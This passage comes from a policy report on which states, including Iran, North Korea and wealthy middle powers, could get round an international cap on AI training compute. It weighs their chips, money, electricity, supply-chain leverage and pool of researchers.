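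The table shows what these sums could buy at smugglers' prices if the buyers spent everything on chips and lost nothing in laundering. The training times again assume one cluster at 35% of its rated speed.

| Money | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's 2025 AI research money, $115.6 million | 1,900 to 2,500 | 133 to 177 | 6,700 to 8,900 |
| North Korea's fake-meeting thefts, $400 million | 6,500 to 8,600 | 38 to 51 | 1,900 to 2,600 |
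| North Korea's thefts in 2025, $2.02 billion | 33,000 to 43,000 | 8 to 10 | 380 to 510 |
| Binance money not frozen, $3.3 billion | 53,000 to 71,000 | 5 to 6 | 230 to 310 |
| Yardstick site, $12 billion to $16 billion | 250,000 | 1 | 66 |

### Which shortage comes first

The Binance money would not pay for the yardstick site at smugglers' prices, but it could pay for a slower training run. It would buy 21,000 to 28,000 GB300 chips, which need about 40 to 60 MW, or 2% of North Korea's average electricity output. They could match the 2025 record in eight to ten months. On paper, North Korea has the money and electricity for such a run.

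North Korea has no known way to get the chips. It would need at least ten orders the size of the largest reported in China, which was for 2,000 chips, along with the switches, cables and cooling equipment for the newest chip model. Every dealer would know that the American authorities were tracing the money. In the base case, China would also be a party to the agreement, so it would have its own reason to stop the trucks at the border.

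A shortage of chips would be Iran's first obstacle as well. If it somehow obtained 100,000 of them, it would next have to protect the data center from air strikes. North Korea has less reason to fear an attack because it has nuclear weapons, so its obstacles after chips at that scale would be money and then electricity.

### The weapons programmes as a precedent

Sanctions have failed to stop either government's weapons programs in the past. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and five more by 2017, while the Security Council kept tightening its restrictions. It had earlier copied Soviet-designed Scud missiles and sold them to Iran, and both states went on to build longer-range missiles. Anyone judging North Korea by its exports and power supply in 1990 would have doubted that it could afford these programs. Its leaders are still willing to impose hardship on the population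 for such programs. The Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* cites a World Food Programme estimate that 40% of the population is undernourished.

The comparison is fair as far as money and smuggling go. Both governments have spent decades buying machine tools, special metals and electronics through front companies, and they could buy chips the same way.

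Iran and North Korea learned to make fissile material themselves, but they can't make advanced AI chips. North Korea mines its own uranium, and its engineers built a reactor at Yongbyon from a 1950s British design that had become public. The reactor can make roughly enough plutonium for one bomb a year. Iranian engineers built thousands of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, from a design that originated in a Dutch plant in the 1970s. Export controls slowed this work, but once the machines were running, neither state needed a foreign seller to make more fissile material. Neither can make anything comparable to Nvidia's GB300. Russia can't either, though its electronics industry is much larger.

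Plutonium also lasts for decades, so a state can build an arsenal from a small yearly output. Chips fail. Suppose smugglers delivered 1,000 GB300s a month and the cluster lost 5% of its chips each month, the worse of IBM's rates. The cluster would never exceed:

1,000 ÷ 0.05 = 20,000 chips

But under a fixed cap, the comparison with weapons would be closer than it first appears. A buyer who trained one model on the growing cluster from the first delivery would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about 25 months, enough to cross a cap set at the 2025 record, provided the deliveries kept coming. The 25,000 chips would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, about as much as the unfrozen Binance money. At the one in four chance of detection assumed earlier, the chance that all 25 deliveries would go unnoticed is less than one in a thousand, though small shipments may be harder to spot and noticing one would not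 recover the chips.

Other governments may attack a programme once they find it, as happened with Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had worked on it for two decades without producing a weapon when Israel and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites in June 2025, including one inside a mountain.

Both governments also had a strong reason to want missiles and bombs, which could deter an invasion. The value of a forbidden model is less certain. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) argues that Pyongyang has historically chosen tools with a large effect relative to their cost. A frontier-scale run would cost billions, and North Korea's hackers and weapons designers can already use models that others have trained. Kim Sang-bae notes that Anthropic found North Korean IT workers using commercial AI services abroad to write code and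 disguise their identities, and that the army demonstrated small models in drones and missiles this October. If an agreement froze the frontier, a model beyond it might become more attractive to a state that expects war.

### A low cap, a patron or someone else's chips

If the parties set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, Iran and North Korea could probably both exceed it. A 90-day run would need 370 H100s, which would cost about $17 million to $23 million at smugglers' prices and draw less than a megawatt, too little for any satellite to detect.

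A patron state could in principle supply Iran or North Korea with a whole cluster. *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in October to expand exchanges in AI, but those talks were between education officials, and Russia has too few chips for its own developers. Chinese factories are the only plausible source of new chips, and they could not easily equip such a site before about 2030. Russia and China have better power grids and their own nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it is hard to see why either would put the cluster in North Korea. A site in Iran would also face the risk of air strikes. Russia or China could instead keep the chips at home and give Iran or North Korea remote access, as China could for Russia.

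Renting chips would be much cheaper than buying them. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.6 million and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about $800 million. Hi-Tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services* reports that Hyuk Kim, whose 2024 study surveys North Korean research, warned that the country could lease computing power from cloud companies and urged those companies to check their customers more carefully. North Korean workers who can get jobs at foreign companies under false names could probably open a cloud account through a front company. They could hide the 370 chips that the smaller run would need for 90 days among a large provider's customers, but not the 184,000 that the larger run would need.

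Hackers might also take over chips without paying. The Binance thieves may have entered through an engineer's laptop with access to internal systems, and a similar intrusion at a cloud company could let hackers run their own work on its chips, but the company would soon notice if thousands of chips stopped running their normal jobs. Stealing a finished model would be easier, since its weights may be only a couple of terabytes. North Korea could then have a frontier model without training one, so parties to an agreement would need to protect their own companies' weights as well as watch for new clusters.

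## Wealthy middle powers, alone or pooled

France, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Canada have much of what Iran and North Korea lack: credit, reliable electricity, strong universities and legal access to Nvidia's chips. People seldom name them as possible havens because they are American allies whose governments mostly ask for AI rules. But some of their researchers and politicians want a frontier model that neither the United States nor China controls, and an agreement could ban that project before it starts.

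### What they have today

Wealthy middle powers have little AI computing capacity today. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI sites combined appear to hold less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. South Korea, Italy and Australia have no major known AI cluster in operation.

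Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5% and forecasts around 2 GW by the end of 2026. It includes every site it could identify of 10 MW or more and assumes that announced projects will open on time, which may explain why its estimate is more favorable than Carnegie's. Two gigawatts would power a million GB300s, ten times as many as at the yardstick site. But many of Europe's chips are older, and they belong to many companies in many countries.

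Announced capacity is far larger. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 GW in Europe by 2031, with 37% of it, or nearly 8 GW, in France. South Korea has announced projects of 3 GW and 1 GW, and Canada has two totalling 3.6 GW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre typically takes 34 months from approval to running chips in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A South Korean project approved today would therefore start up in the spring of 2030.

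Domestic AI companies are also growing, though their budgets are modest. The French developer Mistral has raised $3.5 billion for data centres, according to The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI, middle powers must find* (2026). According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Canada is investing $1.6 billion in its own developer, Cohere. At Epoch's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, which includes chips, these sums would pay for about 90 MW and 40 MW respectively.

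Britain's strongest AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American parent company, so if the United States joined an agreement, it could forbid DeepMind to carry out a banned training run in London.

### The Oxford blueprint

Several groups have proposed pooling these resources. The Taipei Times (2025) carried a call for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would train open base models for anyone to build on. The name refers to the way European governments combined their aircraft industries to compete with Boeing. The most detailed plan comes from 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance programme, argues that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", could build frontier models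 together.

In October 2025, publicly known computing clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) had 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These figures add up to less than a tenth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch's ownership data imply for the whole world, so the ratio between countries is more informative than the totals. The United States had nearly fourteen times as much computing capacity as the other six combined. The six-country total also excludes South Korea, the Netherlands and Norway.

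Abecassis and colleagues rely mostly on planned capacity. Five European "Gigafactories" were supposed to have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the European Commission had not issued its formal call for proposals and that nobody had begun construction.

Their best-known figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The team took Google Scholar's list of the most-cited people who label their field "machine learning" and counted anyone who met either condition. A French researcher who has spent twenty years in California therefore counts towards the 87. The figure shows how many well-known scientists have ties to other countries, but it is weak evidence of how many would move.

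Abecassis and colleagues list several conditions for success. The work should concentrate in a few core sites, fewer than there are member states, so that enough talented people work side by side. Members would share costs and rights to the models in proportion to what they put in, similar to how the physics laboratory CERN handles its members' contributions. Managers would need freedom to act without waiting for every government to agree. The project should rely on new methods instead of matching American spending, and it should commit to responsible development, partly to attract researchers unhappy with the secrecy of private companies.

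According to the notes, the plan also depends on continued access to advanced hardware, mostly from American companies. The project would lose that access if it broke an agreement that the United States had joined.

### The price of a race and the price of breaking a cap

In the essay *The Moonshot*, Carnegie researcher Leicht (2026) estimates that a serious joint project would need about $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on roughly 3 million chips of the GB300's generation and the 5 to 6 GW of data centres to hold them. He sets aside $65 billion for staff and about $80 billion to maintain support among voters and host regions, for example through payments that offset higher electricity prices. He warns that his figures may be well off but trusts their order of magnitude, and he concedes that governments almost certainly won't undertake such a project.

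The table compares these plans at 35% of rated speed, with each group of chips treated as a single cluster and GB300s assumed wherever the hardware is undecided.

| Capacity | Status | H100-equivalents | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany's research computer | Running | 24,000 | 690 | 6,900 |
| Known clusters in the G7 without the United States, 2025 | Spread over six countries | 79,000 | 209 | 2,090 |
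| What Mistral's $3.5 billion could buy | Money raised | 115,000 | 144 | 1,440 |
| One EU Gigafactory | Planned | 250,000 | 66 | 660 |
| All five EU Gigafactories | Planned | 1,250,000 | 13 | 130 |
| Leicht's joint project | Proposal in an essay | 7,500,000 | 2 | 22 |

Leicht's budget is for keeping up with American companies that grow every year. Exceeding a cap set at the 2025 record would take only about a thirtieth of his chips, which any one of the five large economies could afford alone. These economies also have engineers who have worked with large research computers. A fixed cap therefore does more than pooling to bring a forbidden run within these states' reach.

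### Why the chip supply depends on three of them

Most candidate hosts only buy chips, so suppliers that cut off the UAE or India would lose sales. Cutting off South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands would also interrupt production of the suppliers' own new chips, and each of these three countries has a different kind of leverage.

An export ban by South Korea would work fastest, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Output of AI chips would fall as soon as chipmakers used up their stocks of it.

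Unlike the Gulf states, India and Russia, South Korea also has factories that can make advanced processors, which Samsung runs alongside its memory plants. After a cut-off, it could try to make its own training chips, but it would need a good design, spare parts for Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American design software and mature programming tools. Still, its stock of chips might not shrink as steadily as other hosts' would.

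The parties might worry about South Korea more as a seller of memory chips than as a host. If South Korea and China both stayed outside an agreement, Korean memory could remove the main limit on Huawei's output. China could then equip several havens years earlier than its own factories would allow.

The Netherlands has slower leverage through ASML. Chip factories already own their lithography machines, so an embargo would first stop them from expanding and would reduce their output only later, as parts wore out. Over several years the effect would be large. Europe 2031 identifies the supply of these machines as the main limit on growth in AI compute and projects that only about 700 of them will exist by 2031. But the Netherlands doesn't fully control this leverage. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and under American pressure the Dutch government has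 kept the company from selling those machines to China since 2019.

Japan makes many of the other machines in a chip factory and most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers depended on. The chipmakers kept their factories running on stocks, on shipments that Japan continued to license and on supplies from elsewhere, including Belgium. The South Korean government also paid local firms to develop substitutes. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The episode suggests that such controls alarm customers more than they disrupt production, and that they lead customers to find other suppliers.

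Leicht would use all of this as a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the joint project, its members would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asia joined, memory. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby the American government to let the sales continue. He thinks South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom would not reliably take part, and expects the core to be the European Union, Canada and Australia. That membership would weaken the shield, because the group could withhold Dutch lithography machines but not Korean or Japanese exports.

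The shield would also be somewhat weaker against states that had agreed to stop. A government that has capped training needs fewer new chips, so it has less to fear from a shortage. It would still want chips to run existing models, and the same factories and machines make chips for phones, cars and weapons. A Korean or Dutch threat to cut off supply would therefore remain serious, but the parties could hold out longer than companies in a race.

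### When one of them might stay outside

Middle powers' strongest reason to refuse an agreement would be that it froze an American and Chinese lead. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models must choose between falling behind and depending on foreign models, which their owners can withdraw. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would make that choice permanent, because nobody else could legally build models as good as those American and Chinese companies already had.

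A cap near today's frontier, by contrast, would make the leaders wait while others caught up. A joint European and Canadian project could train up to the limit without breaking any rule, and would cost far less than Leicht's $500 billion. Middle powers therefore have more to gain from a high cap than from no agreement, and they have a strong reason to reject a low cap unless it comes with guaranteed access to existing models.

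Recent events have made such guarantees harder to trust. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model. Leicht says the motive was domestic cybersecurity and that nobody seriously considered the effect on allies. The National reported that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI safety institute access to its latest model that summer, the first time it had not done so. A governing council with only American and Chinese members, which Scher and colleagues propose as a first step, would confirm the suspicion that the two powers are writing the rules for everyone else.

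If the United States stayed out, Japan, South Korea and Britain would probably stay out too. They would then be more likely to host American companies than to train a rival model. Chatham House describes this kind of strategy, in which a middle power commits to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access and security.

### What holds them back

Wealthy middle powers have asked for common rules more clearly than almost any other candidates. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Canada, Germany, Australia, the Netherlands and the UAE were among the first signatories. Nine more countries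 signed within weeks, according to *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* (The Independent Singapore).

Britain was missing from the first list, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed the country, in his speech at the United Nations, to leading work on a global agreement. Britain also takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

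On 9 November, France, Britain, Japan, Canada, the Netherlands, four other states and nine companies, including Mistral and Cohere, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They promised shared methods for evaluating frontier models, and the developers promised to keep the ability to shut a model down, even during training. South Korea did not sign, though it hosted the 2024 summit whose company commitments the declaration cites.

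Neither text is legally binding or limits the size of a training run. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such promises have not worked before without regulators to follow them up. The signatures are better evidence that these governments would negotiate than that they would accept a particular cap.

Their alliances would restrain them more. Japan and South Korea host American troops and rely on American nuclear protection. In the 1970s South Korea had a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The United States warned that its security ties with Seoul were at risk, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the plant soon afterwards. South Korea's economy is far stronger now, but it also faces a nuclear-armed North Korea.

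Domestic law would constrain these states less than their political openness would. The EU's AI Act does not ban any model for its size, and it exempts systems built only for military or national security purposes. But parliaments would have to approve the funding, journalists would report on the site, and courts could hear objections to it. Other governments would learn of a forbidden run years before it began, although a state that considered the agreement unjust might willingly announce it.

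France is the most likely of these states to refuse to join an agreement. It has nuclear weapons, a veto in the UN Security Council, plentiful nuclear electricity and the largest share of Europe's planned compute. It also declined to sign the NPT in 1968, said it would behave as though it had, and joined only in 1992. It might likewise follow the limits of an AI agreement without agreeing to be bound by them.

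A French refusal would also make chip controls harder to enforce, because most goods move freely between members of the European Union, including many that need a licence for export outside it. If Germany joined the agreement and France did not, a company could buy chips legally in Germany and take them to France. The parties would have to restrict sales to the whole Union or persuade it to introduce controls at its internal borders, so France's neighbours would have a strong reason to persuade France to join.

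## The people needed to train a frontier model

A government with enough chips would still need people who could train a model on them. Estimates of how many such people there are range from David Luan's "fewer than 150" to the tens of thousands that Scher and colleagues consider able to contribute. The contributor lists that developers often publish for their models help explain why the estimates differ so much.

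### The jobs in a training run

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, has one of the most detailed lists of contributors and credits them by job. It describes six models, the largest with 375 billion weights.

Some engineers keep the cluster running. The K2 team treated hardware faults as routine and wrote a program that checked the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, every half hour. If the loss stayed too high, the program restarted the run from a saved copy. The team still had to rewind the largest model's run 40 times beyond the usual restart, and the worst rewind lost 4,217 steps, or 2% of that phase. Someone also has to watch the program, because it could keep restarting from the same bad copy.

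Other engineers write the software that divides the model and its data among thousands of chips. A data group chooses and cleans the training text, and increasingly generates it. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's training text were synthetic. The people in charge of pre-training decide how large the model should be, how strongly each batch of text should change the weights, and which mixture of data to use. They settle most of this with small experiments beforehand, because the full run costs too much to repeat.

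Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a simulated setting such as a search engine or an office program, software scores the result, and the engineers adjust the weights to favour whatever succeeded. Evaluators test the model throughout, and the others use their findings to decide what to do next.

The table compares K2-Horizon with its predecessor, *K2-V2* (2025), and with the Swiss public model in *Apertus* (2025). A person who did two jobs appears in two rows.

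| Job | K2-V2 | K2-Horizon | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and its software | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Pre-training data | 12 | 11 | 25 |
| Post-training, including its data | 8 | 39 | 35 |

K2-V2's technical lists name 20 different people, and K2-Horizon's name 67. The core team more than tripled in under a year, but the pre-training group grew by only five people. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) credits only five people for all of the training work. Four of them tuned the cluster's network, scaled up the software and did the "emergency debugging".

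These projects were far below frontier scale. The K2-Horizon run that used the most compute trained a smaller model, which uses all 32 billion of its weights on every token. The run took roughly 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the 2025 record. A cluster of 100,000 chips would probably need many more people to operate, because it would have a fault about every half hour.

### Core groups and total staff

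*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has a much longer list, with about 465 people in research and engineering and about 126 in business and compliance. Yet the pre-training run, at 16 billion active weights and 45 trillion tokens, took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the largest K2-Horizon run. Staff numbers seem to depend more on how many experiments and products a company has than on the size of its largest run. DeepSeek's list also probably covers nearly all of the company's technical staff.

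DeepSeek's core research group is smaller than its full list of authors. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (2026), updating their study of the company's researchers for Stanford's Hoover Institution, counted 356 authors on its seven main papers, of whom only 31 worked on all seven. A year earlier the total was 223, and the core group was the same size. Counting who worked on every paper is an imperfect measure of who matters, because it leaves out recent recruits, however brilliant.

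American companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI credits seven leaders and 21 "foundational contributors" for the reasoning research behind o1, its 2024 model. It lists a larger group of core contributors separately. According to a tally on Tony Hou's personal website, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 names 284 people in 815 roles, an average of almost three each.

New companies have started with even fewer people. The 2023 paper on the first model from France's Mistral had 18 authors. Elon Musk founded xAI that same year with eleven colleagues, and two years later it trained Grok 4, the model with the largest published compute estimate as of 2025. xAI had hired many more people by then, but its growth shows how quickly a well-funded core group can build a company.

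A haven aiming for the 2025 record would probably need 20 to 40 people of that calibre and perhaps 100 to 300 competent engineers, who are much easier to find. These numbers are guesses based on author lists, which show who received credit and may include people the project didn't need.

### What is published and what stays private

A haven could build on published work. The K2 team published its training data, the logs of 58 training runs, the code for each stage and 380 saved copies of the models. Engineers elsewhere can see what went wrong in those runs and how the team fixed it.

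Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without the training code, and made the code open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the amount of data or the training time for several of their largest models. Most of the people who know how a training run behaves on 100,000 chips, or which expensive experiments failed, work at a handful of companies.

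Some of this knowledge is built into private data. DeepSeek says it used ordinary post-training methods and attributes essentially all of its gains to better training tasks and environments. Its paper explains how it makes these tasks and environments, but a haven would still have to make its own. DeepSeek also builds tasks from the working sessions and complaints of its employees and outside partners, whereas a secret laboratory would have few users to learn from.

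Teams also learn from their own earlier runs. The K2-Horizon engineers modelled their loss monitor on the one they had used for K2-V2, and avoided a way of dividing work among chips that had taken too much time in the earlier run. A haven would probably waste more time on its first run with 100,000 chips than on its second, and on a slow eleven-month schedule it might have time for only one.

### Where researchers work now

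The AI Index uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people outside China through their AI research, datasets and models. The table gives its 2025 figures for the United States and several candidate hosts. The migration figures are the index's monthly averages multiplied by twelve.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Net arrivals in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 |
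| India | 50,460 | −203 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 |
| France | 18,820 | +1 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 0 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +37 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +31 |

The migration figures are tiny compared with the totals, so Zeki probably misses many moves, but they still show which way people are going. The United States attracted an average of 26 people a month in 2025, down from a peak of about 325 in 2022. The two Gulf states each gained about 1% of their total in a year.

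India's second place is weak evidence of how many people there could lead a frontier run. About 19% of the Indians in the data have a doctorate, compared with 42% in the United States. The Economist counted first authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by the country where they worked in 2025. According to MUFG, a bank that reproduced the figures, 2,152 were in China and 1,810 in the United States, and no other country had more than 244. South Korea, Britain, Canada and France were in the top ten, but India, Russia and the Gulf states were not.

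Conference papers are also a poor guide to engineering skill. A country can train frontier researchers at home. Johnston and Zegart could trace the careers of 271 DeepSeek authors, and 145 of them had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China. Indian engineers at American companies might also return home if Reliance or the government offered them a large enough cluster. But China had thousands of active researchers when DeepSeek started, and India would start with far fewer.

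Russia has been losing IT workers. Those who left early in the war were mostly ordinary programmers, and the AI Index does not list Russia, so it can't be used to tell how many leading AI researchers went with them. The government tried to keep the rest by offering IT workers cheap mortgages and exemption from conscription. Sber evidently kept or hired enough people to train GigaChat 3, but foreigners have little reason to replace those who left. Iran and North Korea would find it even harder to recruit abroad.

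### What a haven could offer

Pay for the best researchers has risen enough to be a significant expense even in a budget that includes chips. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At least five of the 21 foundational contributors to o1 moved to Meta that year. At $100 million each, a core group of 30 would cost $3 billion, compared with about $8 billion for the chips at the 200 MW yardstick site.

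Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha could pay that much, and none of them taxes salaries. The UAE also offers skilled foreigners ten-year residence visas, and its AI university already gives researchers access to a large cluster and permission to publish. Of the candidates, the UAE has the best evidence that it can attract a team, although the university's model institute also has offices in California and France, and the K2-Horizon credits do not show who worked where. In a dispute with the United States, Abu Dhabi might lose the team members who live in California.

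Foreign staff would also be a weakness in the UAE. Nearly nine in ten residents are citizens of other countries, so parties to the agreement could order many of the researchers to stop work. Some would ignore the order, but they would risk their passports, savings and future jobs. India or Russia could staff a project mostly with its own citizens, who have more to fear from their own government than from a foreign one.

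The team does not have to live near the chips, as Chinese companies showed by using data centres in Johor. A haven could let engineers work remotely from several countries. But any engineer in a state that is party to the agreement would be breaking local law, and investigators might find the connection.

### Moving a whole laboratory

Hiring thirty researchers one by one would take time and attract attention. A company that the agreement blocked at home might instead move its existing team to an outside state. Manus, an AI start-up founded in Beijing, moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid American investment restrictions and reach foreign customers, according to *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026). In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion.

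Beijing demanded that Meta undo its purchase of Manus. It also barred two of the co-founders from leaving China while it investigated, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Manus's move abroad had not put its founders beyond Beijing's reach. But the case is a poor guide to what would happen if a frontier laboratory moved, because Manus was known for an AI assistant built on other companies' models and had no huge computing cluster to bring.

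China has since made leaving much harder. The Straits Times reports that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, and that officials decide who needs it by importance rather than rank. Some DeepSeek staff have reportedly had to hand in their passports. Since 15 September the government can also bar anyone from leaving if it believes they endanger "industrial or technological security", or if they break the rules on exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Some executives' spouses and children now need permission too, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

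If China joined an agreement, it could use these powers almost immediately to keep its researchers from working for a haven. If it stayed outside, the same powers would still keep them from working for other havens, so the researchers would stay in China.

The United States has no comparable system for keeping researchers in the country, but it can restrict what they do abroad. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many left their jobs in China as a result. Washington could write a similar rule for forbidden training runs. It would work best on people who wanted to return home or keep assets in America, and least well on foreign researchers, who make up much of the staff at American laboratories.

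American export rules also treat giving controlled technical information to a foreigner as an export. They exempt published information, so they would not cover the K2-Horizon code. They might cover a company's private training code, but officials would have to specify which parts they controlled. In November officials deleted the export category for model weights, so a team could take its weights abroad on a few disks before the government finished drafting a new category.

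Equipment is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and the owners would have no reason to ship them to an outside state. The laboratory would bring its people, code and weights, and depend on the host for everything else. Only a host that already had a cluster would be worth moving to, and in the base case the candidates with large clusters are mostly hosting American operators.

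A frontier company would also have financial reasons not to move. It earns its revenue in the United States, Europe and Asia, where governments in the agreement could ban its products and freeze its accounts. Its shareholders would lose nearly everything, and they could sue or replace the managers before the move. A breakaway group is therefore more likely to move than a whole company. Thirty people with a wealthy backer, such as Humain's planned venture fund, have much less to lose than a firm with billions in annual sales.

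### Whether AI systems can replace staff

A haven might need fewer people if AI systems could write the code and run the experiments. DeepSeek reports that its models are beginning to build their own training tasks. One agent picks a software project and designs a problem, another sets up the test environment, several more attempt the problem, and an inspector agent checks the result and sends faulty tasks for repair. People used to do most of this by hand. DeepSeek calls the models' ability to do this work "far from perfect".

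In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash completed 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and 88% of those in Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. These tasks have a clear goal and an automatic check, unlike choosing which data mixture to commit two months of computing to. The people who make that choice would be the hardest for a haven to hire.

Outside evidence is a reason to be careful with developers' claims about time saved. In 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but programmers' impressions may be no more reliable now.

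Companies with good AI tools are still hiring. DeepSeek announced in June that it would "at least double the size of every department" (Liu 2026, *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*), and the K2 team tripled while automating more of its work. But companies in a race hire to move faster, even if each employee already does more. A haven that only wanted to exceed a fixed cap once could accept a slower pace. The tools would probably reduce its staffing needs most in data preparation, testing and routine debugging, where K2-Horizon needed most of its staff, and least in the core group.

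Parties to an agreement could also refuse a haven access to the best systems, as the US government briefly did to foreigners in June. The haven would still have any open models it had downloaded. The K2 team found that the largest K2-Horizon model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of using software tools, but was weaker at expert-level science.

As with Russia's borrowing from Chinese models, the haven might get no better tools until it finished a prohibited training run of its own. The resulting model could help its engineers with the next run, and no party to the agreement could withdraw it.

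## How to rank the candidates

A score that added up each country's strengths would hide what it lacks. Saudi Arabia has money, Russia has electricity, India has engineers and South Korea has memory factories, but none of these alone is enough for a frontier-scale run. The candidates should also be compared on the same task. Suppose that each government decides at the end of 2027 to carry out a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published estimate for any run as of 2025. Comparing their ability to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would separate few of them, because even Iran could probably do it.

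### Chips the host controls

The most useful indicator is the number of working chips that a government, or a company it can command, could switch to a new training run without help from abroad. Nobody publishes this number. Epoch AI has data on which countries imported chips and which companies bought them, but its ownership data don't include where each company's chips are. Researchers therefore have to find out who owns the chips and who runs them at each large site.

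The location of chips alone is a poor basis for ranking states. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that about 24% of China's compute at the end of 2026 will be in data centres abroad, with three-quarters of those centres in South-East Asia. If the chips are split the same way, Chinese customers would be using about 830,000 H100-equivalents there, more than three times the yardstick site. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. If he is right, Thailand can host such a run, but that is no evidence that Thai engineers could repeat it.

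The best source for the share of chips under foreign operators is an Oxford census of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the companies' 225 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) had AI chips, and these regions were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had hardware for training. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by a domestic company. The census leaves out smaller firms such as G42, Humain and Reliance, so it understates local control in several candidate states.

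A contract that calls a system "sovereign" doesn't establish who has the passwords, so that still needs to be checked. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give governments more control over computing and data, but often only change the form of their dependence.

The number of data centres is an even worse measure. On Stanford HAI's list for 2025, Russia has 251, more than Japan (222) or India (153), and the UAE is not in the top fifteen. Stanford warns that such counts ignore size and computing power. Data-centre capacity in megawatts is also misleading, because it includes ordinary servers. Singapore has an estimated 1.6 GW in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, but the largest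 known AI projects of companies based there are in Malaysia.

### Power, money and people

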